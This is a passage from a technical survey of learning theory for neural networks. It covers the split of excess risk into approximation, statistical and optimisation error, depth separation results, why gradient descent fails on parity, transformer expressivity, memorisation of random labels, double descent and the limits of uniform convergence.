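The deviation Δ counts twice because the argument replaces risk with empirical risk at f_out, then empirical risk with risk at f_F. The same reasoning, with f_ERM in place of f_F, shows that the two versions of optimisation error differ by at most 2Δ. They are nearly equal when the sample is large enough to estimate every function's risk accurately.

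A bound on the expected excess risk needs only one of the two deviations, because the best-in-class predictor does not depend on the sample and so its expected empirical risk equals its risk. In *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) replace the remaining deviation with a measure of stability, which is how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. Unlike Δ, this measure depends on the algorithm and the number of steps. For convex, smooth losses, they prove that the worst-case sum of the stability measure and the empirical gap is at least a constant divided by √n, whatever the number of steps, so an algorithm that converges faster must be less stable.

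### Proofs that cover all three errors

For a guarantee about a trained network, the bounds on all three errors must apply to the same network. Results proved separately often don't meet this condition. Barron's bound on the total error, for example, assumes that the network is the exact minimiser. Later authors proved that gradient descent can minimise the empirical risk of very large networks, but Kohler (2025) points out in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* that these networks can do badly on new data. More precisely, Drews and Kohler (2023) note in *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* that networks that minimise the empirical risk can miss the best possible rate of convergence.

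Jiao and colleagues' review describes in detail a theorem by Kohler, Cho and Krzyżak that covers all three errors in regression. The network consists of many small sub-networks with the same shape and the same input. Its output is a weighted sum of the sub-networks' outputs, and the absolute values of these output weights add up to at most a fixed limit M. Projected gradient descent trains the network, starting from random weights inside the sub-networks and output weights of zero. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest permitted values, which keeps the inner weights within a distance of 1 from their starting values and the output weights within the limit. It returns the network with the lowest empirical risk found during training.

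The proof compares the trained network with one constructed by hand to approximate the target, so it does not use the ERM. If there are enough random sub-networks, some will start close to each sub-network in the construction. With the inner weights held fixed, squared loss is a convex function of the output weights, so gradient descent can find a combination that fits the sample nearly as well as the constructed network. The argument still holds when the inner weights change, because their movement is limited. The statistical bound depends on M and on the shape of one sub-network, but not on the number of sub-networks.

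The theorem assumes independent examples, inputs in the unit cube, outcomes whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, and a target with β bounded derivatives, where β need not be a whole number. With d inputs, the expected excess risk is at most of order

(log n)⁵ · n^(−β/(2β + d)).

The best possible rate for such targets has twice this exponent. With two derivatives and 20 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as much data at the best rate and 4,096 times as much at the proved rate, even ignoring the logarithms.

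The required network size is further from practice than the rate. The number of sub-networks must grow faster than n^(c(log n + 1)) for some constant c. With c = 1 and n = 1,000 examples, this is already about 5 × 10²³. So many are needed because the sub-networks get deeper as n grows, which makes each less likely to start with nearly the right weights. The number of training steps is n² times the square of the number of sub-networks.

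Jiao and colleagues needed far fewer sub-networks in their own experiment. They solved a one-dimensional differential equation with 8 to 512 of them, using gradient descent without projection. As the network grew, the median relative error fell from 4.3 to 0.11 per cent and the inner weights moved less. The problem was easy and had no noise, so the experiment is better evidence for the assumption that the inner weights move little than for the rate.

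Kohler improves the rate to n^(−2β/(2β + d) + ε) for any ε > 0 and β ≥ 1/2, which is nearly the best possible rate. The proof uses sub-networks with a sigmoid activation and needs no projection, but it relies on specific choices of the starting weights, step size and number of steps. Kohler also shows the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights and leaves the inner weights at their random starting values. The theorem therefore doesn't show any benefit from learning the features, although in Barron's comparison with fixed basis functions the advantage came from adjustable units.

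Theory that assumes exact minimisation gives faster rates for some targets. If the target is built up from functions of only K variables each, least-squares networks can learn at a rate that depends on K instead of d. With two derivatives and K = 2, the exponent is 2/3, compared with 1/6 for a general target of 20 inputs. For networks trained by gradient descent, Kohler cites a similar gain only for a simpler kind of target and a modified network. Drews and Kohler cite another result in which gradient descent achieves n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm, for targets whose Fourier transform decays fast enough. This matches the exponent of Barron's 1994 bound without assuming exact minimisation.

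None of these theorems covers every target that a network can represent, and gradient descent fails to learn some of these targets, such as parity. Work on other settings continues. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) studies examples that are not independent, and *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* (2023) studies a classifier built from a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

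Jiao and colleagues report no complete guarantee for a language model. The closest result they describe in detail is for transformers that predict a number from a window of recent observations, and it assumes exact minimisation. Its error bound falls as n^(−β/(β + kL)), up to logarithms, where k is the number of measurements at each time, L is the length of the window and β is at most 1. With β = 1, k = 10 and L = 100, halving this bound takes 2¹⁰⁰¹ times as much data.

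For next-token prediction, Jiao and colleagues bound the error in the probability that a model assigns to a response. They eliminate the approximation error by assuming that the class contains a network that reproduces the true probabilities in every context. The construction they cite has a width of order V^(L+1) for a vocabulary of V tokens and sequences of length L. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of ten tokens, that is about 5 × 10⁵¹. They treat the optimisation error as an assumed limit on how far the trained model's probabilities may differ from those of the ERM, and do not estimate how it shrinks during training.

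A proof for real language models would have to cover attention and the other transformer components, as well as training algorithms that use noisy gradients from small batches. Adam, which is widely used, also rescales each step according to past gradients. Complete guarantees exist for SGD and for gradient descent without projection, but only for particular regression models. Even a proof that training brings the average log-loss close to its minimum would not bound the error on every prompt, because rare contexts contribute little to the average.

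## 2015 to 2026: what deep networks can represent and what training finds

Barron's bounds and the universal approximation theorems concern networks with one hidden layer. Since 2015, theorists have proved that for some targets, deeper networks achieve the same approximation error with far fewer units. Other proofs show that training often cannot find the networks whose existence these results establish.

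### Tents composed with tents

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a tent-shaped function τ, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLU units compute it, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise:

τ(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)).

The output lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input of a second tent. τ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1, and the second tent rises and falls once in each half. Composing two tents therefore gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and composing k tents gives 2^k pieces with 2k layers and 3k units.

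Increasing a network's width generally adds far fewer linear pieces than increasing its depth, because adding functions at most sums their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. With a single input, a hidden layer of m ReLU units produces at most m + 1 pieces, and l layers of m units produce at most (2m)^l.

Telgarsky's test consists of n = 2^k evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The k tents label every point correctly. A function with t pieces crosses the threshold of 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so its predicted label is constant on each of at most 2t intervals. Because the true labels alternate, a constant prediction is right on at most one more point than it is wrong in each interval. The error rate is therefore at least 1/2 − t/n. With k = 20, or about a million points, a network of 60 units in 40 layers classifies every point correctly,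 but a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units misclassifies at least 40 per cent. As with exclusive-or, the Bayes risk is zero, so 40 per cent is a lower bound on the shallow network's approximation error.

The minimum width in Telgarsky's theorem falls sharply as layers are added. For k = 100, a two-layer network needs at least about 2 × 10¹⁴ units per layer to get its error below 1/6. For ten layers the minimum is 416, although the theorem does not guarantee that 416 are enough. The example is artificial because composing a hundred tent maps produces slopes of magnitude 2¹⁰⁰, and the labels depend on the hundredth binary digit of the input. Standard double-precision numbers have only 53 significant binary digits.

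*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to deeper comparisons. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average distance of 1/64. For k = 20, the deeper network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with about a million units still cannot match it. The same paper shows that few complicated functions can be represented this compactly, even with depth. A network with p parameters and l layers gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong on most random labellings of roughly p·l² points, ignoring logarithmic factors.

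These examples need only one input, so the advantage comes from composition and not from high-dimensional geometry, as *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a separation that does depend on dimension, using a target that depends only on the length of the input vector. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a network with two hidden layers can first compute the squared length, one coordinate at a time, and then apply a function of that single number. A network with one hidden layer stays a constant distance from the target on average unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

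### The cost of a smooth target

Tents are also useful for approximating ordinary functions. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, applied them to x², the curve in the running example. Let τ_s stand for s tents in a row. Then

x² ≈ x − τ₁(x)/4 − τ₂(x)/16 − … − τ_m(x)/4^m,

with a largest error of 4^(−m−1). Each extra term halves the spacing of the points at which a chain of straight segments meets the curve, which divides the error by four. Nine tents, or 27 units, bring the error just below one in a million. A single hidden layer needs at least 353 units for this, because a straight segment of width h cannot follow x² more closely than h²/8.

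A network that can square can also multiply, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and can therefore compute polynomials. Yarotsky divides the unit cube into N^d cells, where d is the number of inputs, and uses a Taylor polynomial near each. If all the target's derivatives up to order s are at most 1, the polynomials are off by at most order N^(−s). The number of parameters W grows like N^d, apart from a logarithm, so the error at the worst point is of order

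W^(−s/d).

If this error is ε, the approximation error under squared loss is at most ε² for any distribution of inputs.

For s = 1, ten inputs and an error of 0.1, with the hidden constants set to 1, the formula gives 0.1^(−10), or ten billion, parameters. Halving the error multiplies this number by 1,024. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 inputs, the number would be 10³⁰⁷². More smoothness helps less than the formula suggests. For ten inputs and s = 10, it gives W = 10, but a single polynomial of degree nine in ten variables has 92,378 coefficients, so the constants can't be ignored here.

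DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, had already proved a matching lower bound for every model with W parameters, neural or not, if the parameters depend continuously on the target. The topological argument uses targets built by dividing the cube into more than W cells of width 1/N and putting a bump in each, pointing up or down. The height of each bump is at most of order N^(−s), which keeps the derivatives within the limit. A continuous rule that maps these targets to only W parameters must give the same parameters to some target f and its negative, −f, where the tallest bump in f has the maximum allowed height. The model then returns the same function for both, so its error on at least one of them is no smaller than that height, which is of order W^(−s/d).

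Discontinuous rules can do better, but VC dimension limits how much. A network that approximates every combination of bumps can produce every yes-or-no pattern on N^d points, so its VC dimension is at least N^d. A ReLU network with W weights has VC dimension at most of order W², so the error cannot fall faster than W^(−2s/d), whose exponent is twice that of the continuous case.

Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed that networks can reach this limit for s = 1. The construction starts with a coarse approximation of the target. It then stores the remaining detail of each patch in the digits of a single weight, and a long chain of layers extracts them. The depth has to grow almost in proportion to W. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the number of parameters falls from ten billion to 100,000, in a network 30 units wide and about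 a hundred layers deep.

This gain depends on weights with unlimited digits. If every weight has b bits, there are at most 2^(bW) networks, and they cannot produce all patterns on more than bW points. At fixed precision, the exponent therefore returns to s/d. The discontinuity also complicates training, because two nearly identical targets can require very different weights and gradient descent changes weights gradually. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020), which also beats the continuous rate, notes that the 1989 theorem is a worst-case result. Most functions of practical interest might still allow a continuous choice.

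A more plausible explanation of why networks need so few parameters is that real targets have structure. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) considers functions built as a binary tree whose nodes each combine two numbers. A deep network with the same tree needs to approximate only functions of two variables. Ten inputs require nine such functions, and each needs about 0.1^(−2) = 100 parameters when s = 1.

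| Target and choice of weights, for s = 1 and ten inputs | Parameters for an error of 0.1 | Factor for halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| General target, weights continuous in the target | 10,000,000,000 | 1,024 |
| General target, any weights, very deep network | 100,000 | 32 |
| Binary tree of two-input functions | 900 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the network's connections match the target's tree structure. Barron's Fourier condition also avoids exponential growth in network size as the input dimension increases. Both are assumptions about the target, and an analyst with real data can rarely check either.

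### Why gradients hardly depend on the parity

Parity, the example from Minsky and Papert, shows how little the existence of a small representation guarantees. Suppose the inputs are 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if c, the number of ones in some unknown subset of them, is odd, and 0 if it is even. Seven tents applied in succession to c/128 compute this label, so 21 units are enough for any of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities. The networks for different parities differ only in which inputs have non-zero weights.

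A sample of 110 random examples is also almost always enough to identify the right parity. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so by Vapnik and Chervonenkis's early bound, the chance that any wrong parity fits all 110 examples is below 2^(−10), or about 0.1 per cent. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in a fraction of a second.

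Gradient descent nevertheless fails, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Write the label h(x) as +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and let the loss be half the squared difference. If g(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight, the gradient for that weight is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

Only the second term, the correlation between the label and g, depends on the target. Since different parities are uncorrelated, they act like perpendicular axes, so the squares of these correlations over all 2^d parities add up to E[g(x)²] and average E[g(x)²]/2^d. For 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15), times the size of g.

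Rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic and sampling noise are both far larger than that. An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n of the size of g, so detecting the signal would take around 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Training therefore follows almost the same path whatever the target is. The argument applies to any differentiable network, so a better architecture does not help unless it encodes information about the target. In the experiments that accompany the theorem, networks trained on 30-bit inputs did no better than guessing.

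The theorem concerns a parity drawn at random from a large set. It does not cover a parity known in advance, because training could then start at the right weights. If the parity is known to depend on only three of the 100 bits, there are 161,700 candidates, and the average squared correlation can be as large as 1/161,700 of E[g(x)²], which is small but detectable. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon later showed that SGD on single examples can learn parities in principle. The theorem does not rule this out, but their network is designed so that the updates carry out another algorithm, which is very different from ordinary training.

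The 21-unit network has no approximation error, and with a few thousand examples its ERM would have little statistical error. Training returns a network with a risk of about 1/2, so nearly all the excess risk is optimisation error. If a much larger network memorised its training sample, the same excess risk would count as statistical error, as it did for von Luxburg and Schölkopf's memorising rule.

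### When shallow networks fail completely

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) connected this problem to depth in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. They proved that gradient descent can efficiently learn a target with a deep network only if a shallow network of reasonable size can approximate the target at least weakly, meaning better than a trivial guess by a margin that is not vanishingly small. Intuitively, as with parity, the gradient has to pick up some correlation between the target and fairly simple functions early in training.

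Telgarsky's tents fall far short of this condition. For k = 100, a network with one hidden layer of a million units beats guessing by less than 10^(−24). Malach and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn several functions that theorists had used to show the power of depth, even with networks deep enough to represent them. Both shallow and deep networks end up close to guessing on these functions, shallow ones because of approximation error and deep ones because of optimisation error.

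The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Malach and colleagues give an exact criterion for a different kind of learner, which receives only averages over the data, each with a small error. Such a learner can efficiently learn a class of targets if and only if some kernel method, which fits a linear function of fixed features, can weakly approximate the class. If depth helps in practice, it is probably on targets that shallow networks can already partly approximate, which the most dramatic separation theorems do not cover.

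### Targets that samples cannot reveal

A different algorithm can learn parity easily, but Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that for other targets no algorithm can achieve the rates of approximation theory, even with unlimited computing time and noise-free data. For functions that networks approximate quickly as W grows, the error at the worst point can fall with the number of sampled values at an exponent of at most 1/d, however fast the approximation rate.

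A small network shows why. With ten inputs, let

f(x) = ReLU(0.05 − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x₁₀ − c₁₀|).

This is a bump of height 0.05 around the point c. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value, so 21 units represent f exactly. The cube divides into ten billion cells of width 0.1, so any sample with fewer points leaves a cell empty, and c may be the centre of that cell. Every sampled value is then zero for both f and −f. Every algorithm therefore returns the same function for both targets, so its error at c is at least 0.05 for one of them.

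This failure is statistical error, because the class contains the target and computing time is unlimited. It matters mainly to people who need accuracy at every input, as in safety-critical or scientific computations. The bump covers less than 10^(−16) of the cube, so it hardly changes the excess risk if the inputs are uniformly distributed. Grohs and Voigtlaender's limits for the mean squared error are therefore weaker.

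### Parity and transformers

Transformers combine information from different positions by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the inputs. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer can represent parity if it uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. But in experiments, transformers consistently fail to learn parity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that explains why suitable weights are hard to find.

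Their transformer has a fixed number of layers L and a fixed width D, while the number of input bits N grows. The codes for symbols and positions are fixed, and the other parameters come from a bounded set. The transformer recognises a function at length N only if its output has the right sign and exceeds a fixed margin on every string of that length.

The result depends on a small constant ε, which programmers usually add to the variance in layer normalisation to prevent division by zero. If ε is above zero, normalisation can amplify differences only by a limited factor. Changing one of N bits then changes the output by at most C/N for some constant C, so no choice of parameters can recognise any non-constant function once N is large enough.

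For parity, this is approximation error if training uses log-loss. Flipping one bit always reverses the correct label but barely changes the output, so a confident right answer on one string implies a confident wrong answer on the other. The average log-loss is therefore at least ln 2 − C/(2N), which approaches the loss from giving each label probability 1/2 as N grows. Under 0/1 loss there may be no approximation error, since tiny outputs with the right signs would be enough.

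The main theorem covers ε = 0, where the amplification has no limit and Chiang and Cholak's construction is possible. It concerns sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string whose flip would change the answer. Draw the parameters at random, either uniformly or from certain normal distributions. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large N, the transformer has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

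strings with sensitivity zero. Parity has none, because every flip changes the answer. The transformers that compute parity at arbitrarily large lengths therefore occupy zero volume in the parameter space. This is not just because insensitive functions are more common. A random yes-or-no function of many bits has a string with sensitivity zero only about 63 per cent of the time.

Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable", but their theorem proves only that random initialisation misses them. They argue, without proof, that training will miss them too. Zero volume alone doesn't prevent learning, since the exact slope of the best straight line also has zero volume among all slopes, and least squares converges to it. They support the claim about training with earlier theory that links generalisation to the volume of good parameters, and with experiments in which transformers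 trained on parity did not reach the right sensitivities.

The theorem also gives no definite result for any particular string length N. With a width of 768 and 12 layers, the guaranteed number of insensitive strings is about N²⁷. There are only 2^N strings, so the guarantee cannot take effect until N exceeds about 200, and the real threshold may be much higher. The theorem rules out the function that returns the first bit, since every string has sensitivity 1, yet transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths. Majority, which asks whether most of the bits are ones, has exponentially many insensitive strings, so the theorem does not rule it out, and transformers learn it well.

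If parameters that compute parity exist but training does not find them, the failure is optimisation error, as it was for ordinary networks. The theorem alone does not establish that the failure is of this kind, because it describes transformers before training.

### From representation to positive results

For some other tasks, being able to represent a solution does lead to a learning guarantee. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) starts from C-RASP, a small programming language whose counting and comparison steps compile into transformer weights. The paper's learner draws weights at random from a finite list of values until the transformer makes no mistakes on the training sample. If a small transformer can run the program, the number of examples needed for a given error rate grows in proportion to depth times width. An estimate based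 on counting all the parameters would grow with depth times width squared.

The example is a program of seven operations that checks whether brackets balance. Even in the smallest case the formula allows, copying the small transformer into the larger one fixes 13,860 weights. With two possible values per weight, the proof guarantees only that each draw succeeds with probability at least 2^(−13,860). The true probability may be much higher, because the proof covers just one way of encoding the program. This learner returns an ERM, so the result bounds the statistical error but does not address how hard the search is.

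In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent on a one-layer transformer recovers targets that average the inputs at certain fixed positions, then apply a linear map and sometimes a ReLU. One example is a convolution layer with average pooling, which is common in image recognition. The excess loss falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps. Unlike in parity, each relevant position correlates with the outcome on its own, so the gradient contains information about which positions matter.

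In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the transformer can come arbitrarily close to the target and training uses the exact population loss, so all the excess loss is optimisation error. Their convergence proof requires normally distributed inputs and attention that depends only on position. In experiments, they saw the same convergence on real data and in set-ups that did not match these assumptions exactly.

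## 2017 to 2026: networks large enough to fit random labels

Classical theory gives no guarantee for a class that can fit every possible set of training labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard image networks form such a class. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks without changing the settings.

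Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. The table gives results for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the training images. With the real labels, all of these networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
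|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

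Explicit regularisation does not account for the good results on real labels. Switching it off lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 89 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet it fell further, from 78 to 60 per cent, but this is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing.

With ten equally likely random labels, every classifier has a risk of 0.9, so none has any excess risk. But the trained network's empirical risk is zero, so the gap is 0.9. A bound that depends only on the class and the sample size must also hold for random labels, so its ε is at least 0.9. The same ε applies to the real labels, so the bound on the statistical error, 2ε, is at least 1.8. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound is useless. This rules out both VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations, since Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the given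 inputs.

A network does not need many parameters to memorise a sample. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, place one kink just before each projected point, and set the slope changes from left to right so that the function passes through every label. For CIFAR10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

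### Bias and variance in wide networks

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured how much wide networks vary from one training sample to another. For each width, they trained 50 networks with one hidden layer on samples drawn with replacement from the original training set. Bias and variance both fell as width increased, on handwritten digits, CIFAR10 and photographs of house numbers. Both also fell with only 100 training digits.

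Neal and colleagues also trained networks from several random starting points on each of several training samples. The variation in predictions between starting points fell with width, while the variation between samples rose slowly and then levelled off. Wider networks varied less overall because their predictions depended less on the initial weights. They call the variation between starting points "variance due to optimization", but it is not optimisation error, since networks can differ in their predictions even when all of them fit the training data perfectly.

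The result comes from samples redrawn from one data set, which overlap and so only approximate fresh samples. With 100 training images of digits, bias fell steadily with width only when the step size was tuned for each width. Increasing depth gave a different pattern from increasing width.

Neal and colleagues also re-examined the plots in Geman and colleagues' 1992 paper and found that its neural network experiments do not support the claim that variance increases with the number of hidden units. Geman and colleagues had attributed the mismatch to training that had not converged, and kept the claim. Their evidence for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods is convincing, so Neal asks only that textbooks stop presenting the trade-off as universal.

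### Double descent in a linear model

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed a "double descent" curve that combines the old pattern with the new one. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit its training sample perfectly. Beyond that size, the error falls again. They found this curve in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles.

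Linear regression can produce the same curve. Let there be 201 independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, and let

y = x₁ + 0.1(x₂ + … + x₂₀₁).

There is no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1 + 200 × 0.01 = 3. A linear model without an intercept uses the first p inputs and learns from 100 examples. Its approximation error, A, is the sum of the squared coefficients of the inputs it leaves out.

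For p up to 98, least squares has one solution. The omitted inputs act as noise with variance A, and the expected statistical error is Ap/(99 − p). Above p = 100, infinitely many weight settings fit the sample perfectly. If we take the one with the smallest sum of squares, the expected statistical error for p of 102 or more is

(3 − A)(1 − 100/p) + 100A/(p − 101).

The first term arises because 100 examples leave some directions in the input space unconstrained, and the smallest solution puts no weight on those directions. The second term comes from fitting the omitted inputs as if they were signal.

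| Inputs used | Approximation error | Statistical error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 51 | 1.5 | 1.59 | 3.09 |
| 91 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| 151 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 2.34 |
| 201 | 0 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

The approximation error falls steadily down the table, so the peak comes entirely from statistical error. With 99 to 101 inputs, the sample only just determines the weights, which can become enormous. The expected error is then infinite. More inputs allow perfect fits with smaller weights.

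The largest model is not always the best. If we add noise with variance 1 to y, the excess risk is 2.51 with all 201 inputs and 2.03 with only one input. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) notes later work by Belkin and colleagues in which the curve can have any number of peaks. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that counting effective parameters restores the usual U-shaped curve for several methods other than deep learning.

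### Which perfect fit is the ERM?

The identity from the start of this subject still holds for the model with 201 inputs. The approximation error is zero and the excess risk of the smallest-weight solution is 1.51. But every perfect fit is an ERM, so how much of that excess risk is statistical error depends on which ERM we compare the solution with.

| ERM used as the reference | Statistical error | Optimisation error | Excess risk |
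|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest-weight fit itself | 1.51 | 0 | 1.51 |
| The true function | 0 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| A perfect fit with an excess risk of 100 | 100 | −98.49 | 1.51 |

Bottou and Bousquet assumed in 2007 that the empirical risk had a unique minimiser, which avoided having to choose between several. An overparameterised model can have many, so an analyst has to state which one the optimisation error is measured against. If it is the fit that the algorithm would reach if it ran for ever, the error measures the effect of stopping early. If it is the minimiser with the lowest expected risk, the error measures how much worse the algorithm's fit is than the best perfect fit. Both conventions are consistent, but values from one cannot be compared with values from the other.

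Measuring optimisation error by the empirical gap removes the ambiguity, because all ERMs have the same empirical risk. But the resulting bound on the excess risk contains 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class. This makes the bound useless if the class can fit any labels.

The approximation error is exactly zero in the linear example and probably near zero for large image networks. These networks reach perfect training accuracy even on random labels, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that their approximation error is small.

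### Can uniform convergence work for a smaller class?

The class of all weight settings may be the wrong one to bound, and after the random-label experiment many theorists derived bounds for only those networks whose weights stay small or close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked two such bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds nearly fivefold, because training moved the weights further from their starting values. Training updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

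Nagarajan and Kolter then gave an example in which no choice of smaller class helps. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label y = ±1, and a noise part with D coordinates. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step on m examples. With the sizes chosen, the signal part always adds 4 to the score in favour of the right label. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, they add a random amount to the score, with standard deviation 32√(m/D).

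With m = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, that standard deviation is 1. The classifier errs on a new example only when the noise goes against the signal by more than four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000. On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise vector, which adds about 32 to the score for the right label. This brings the total to about 36, so the training error is zero.

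If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the score for the right label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Yet the reversed sample is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence requires a collection of samples, with total probability at least 1 − δ, on which the risk and empirical risk of every function in the class differ by at most ε. If δ is at most 1/4, any such collection contains some sample together with its reversed copy. The classifier learned from that sample has a risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the copy, so ε must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training returns, all of which predict well.

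Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every one of the new points, although its error on fresh points was small. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

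The proof concerns particular algorithms and distributions, and it covers only two-sided guarantees, the kind that existing techniques provide. It leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay. It also does not contradict Vapnik's result that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that Vapnik's result is about whether a whole problem is learnable, and that one algorithm can still do well on one distribution without uniform convergence.

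Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still help bound the risk. They compare the learned predictor with a surrogate that fits the training data less closely but belongs to a class with a good uniform bound. In the linear example, a natural surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's risk, and a separate calculation shows that the two classifiers rarely disagree on new inputs. This method is sound, but Nagarajan and Kolter's main point still holds, because the separate calculation has to use the randomness of the noise, which a uniform bound ignores.

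### Limiting the size of the weights

Counting parameters treats a tiny weight and a huge one alike. Jiao and colleagues review bounds that instead limit a norm. For each layer, take the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit, including its bias, but count it as at least 1 in the hidden layers. Multiply these numbers over all layers and require the product to be at most K. For ReLU networks with L layers and d inputs between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is then at most

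2K·√(L + 2 + ln(d + 1))/√n.

The bound does not depend on the width of the layers. With five layers, 784 inputs and 50,000 examples, it is 0.33 for K = 10, but 3.3 for K = 100, which is too large to be useful.

A limit on K also restores the trade-off between approximation and statistical error. For targets with β bounded derivatives, the worst-case approximation error of wide enough networks, before squaring, falls as K^(−β/(d + 1)), while the statistical bound grows in proportion to K. Balancing the two gives an excess risk of order n^(−β/(d + 1 + 2β)) under squared loss, assuming exact minimisation. With two derivatives and 20 inputs, halving the excess risk at this rate takes about 5,800 times as much data, compared with 64 times at the best possible rate. Yang and Zhou have since proved nearly the best rate for networks with one hidden layer and targets that are not too smooth.

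In the linear example, the smallest-weight fit has a weight vector about 1.22 long, while the true function's is √3, or 1.73. If we restrict the class to linear functions with weight vectors at most as long as that fit's, its best member is the true function scaled down to length 1.22, so the approximation error rises from zero to 0.51², or 0.26. The statistical error is about 1.25. The class contains only one perfect fit, so the ERM is unique again. However, this limit comes from the sample, and a guarantee needs a limit fixed in advance or a penalty for trying several, as in structural risk minimisation.

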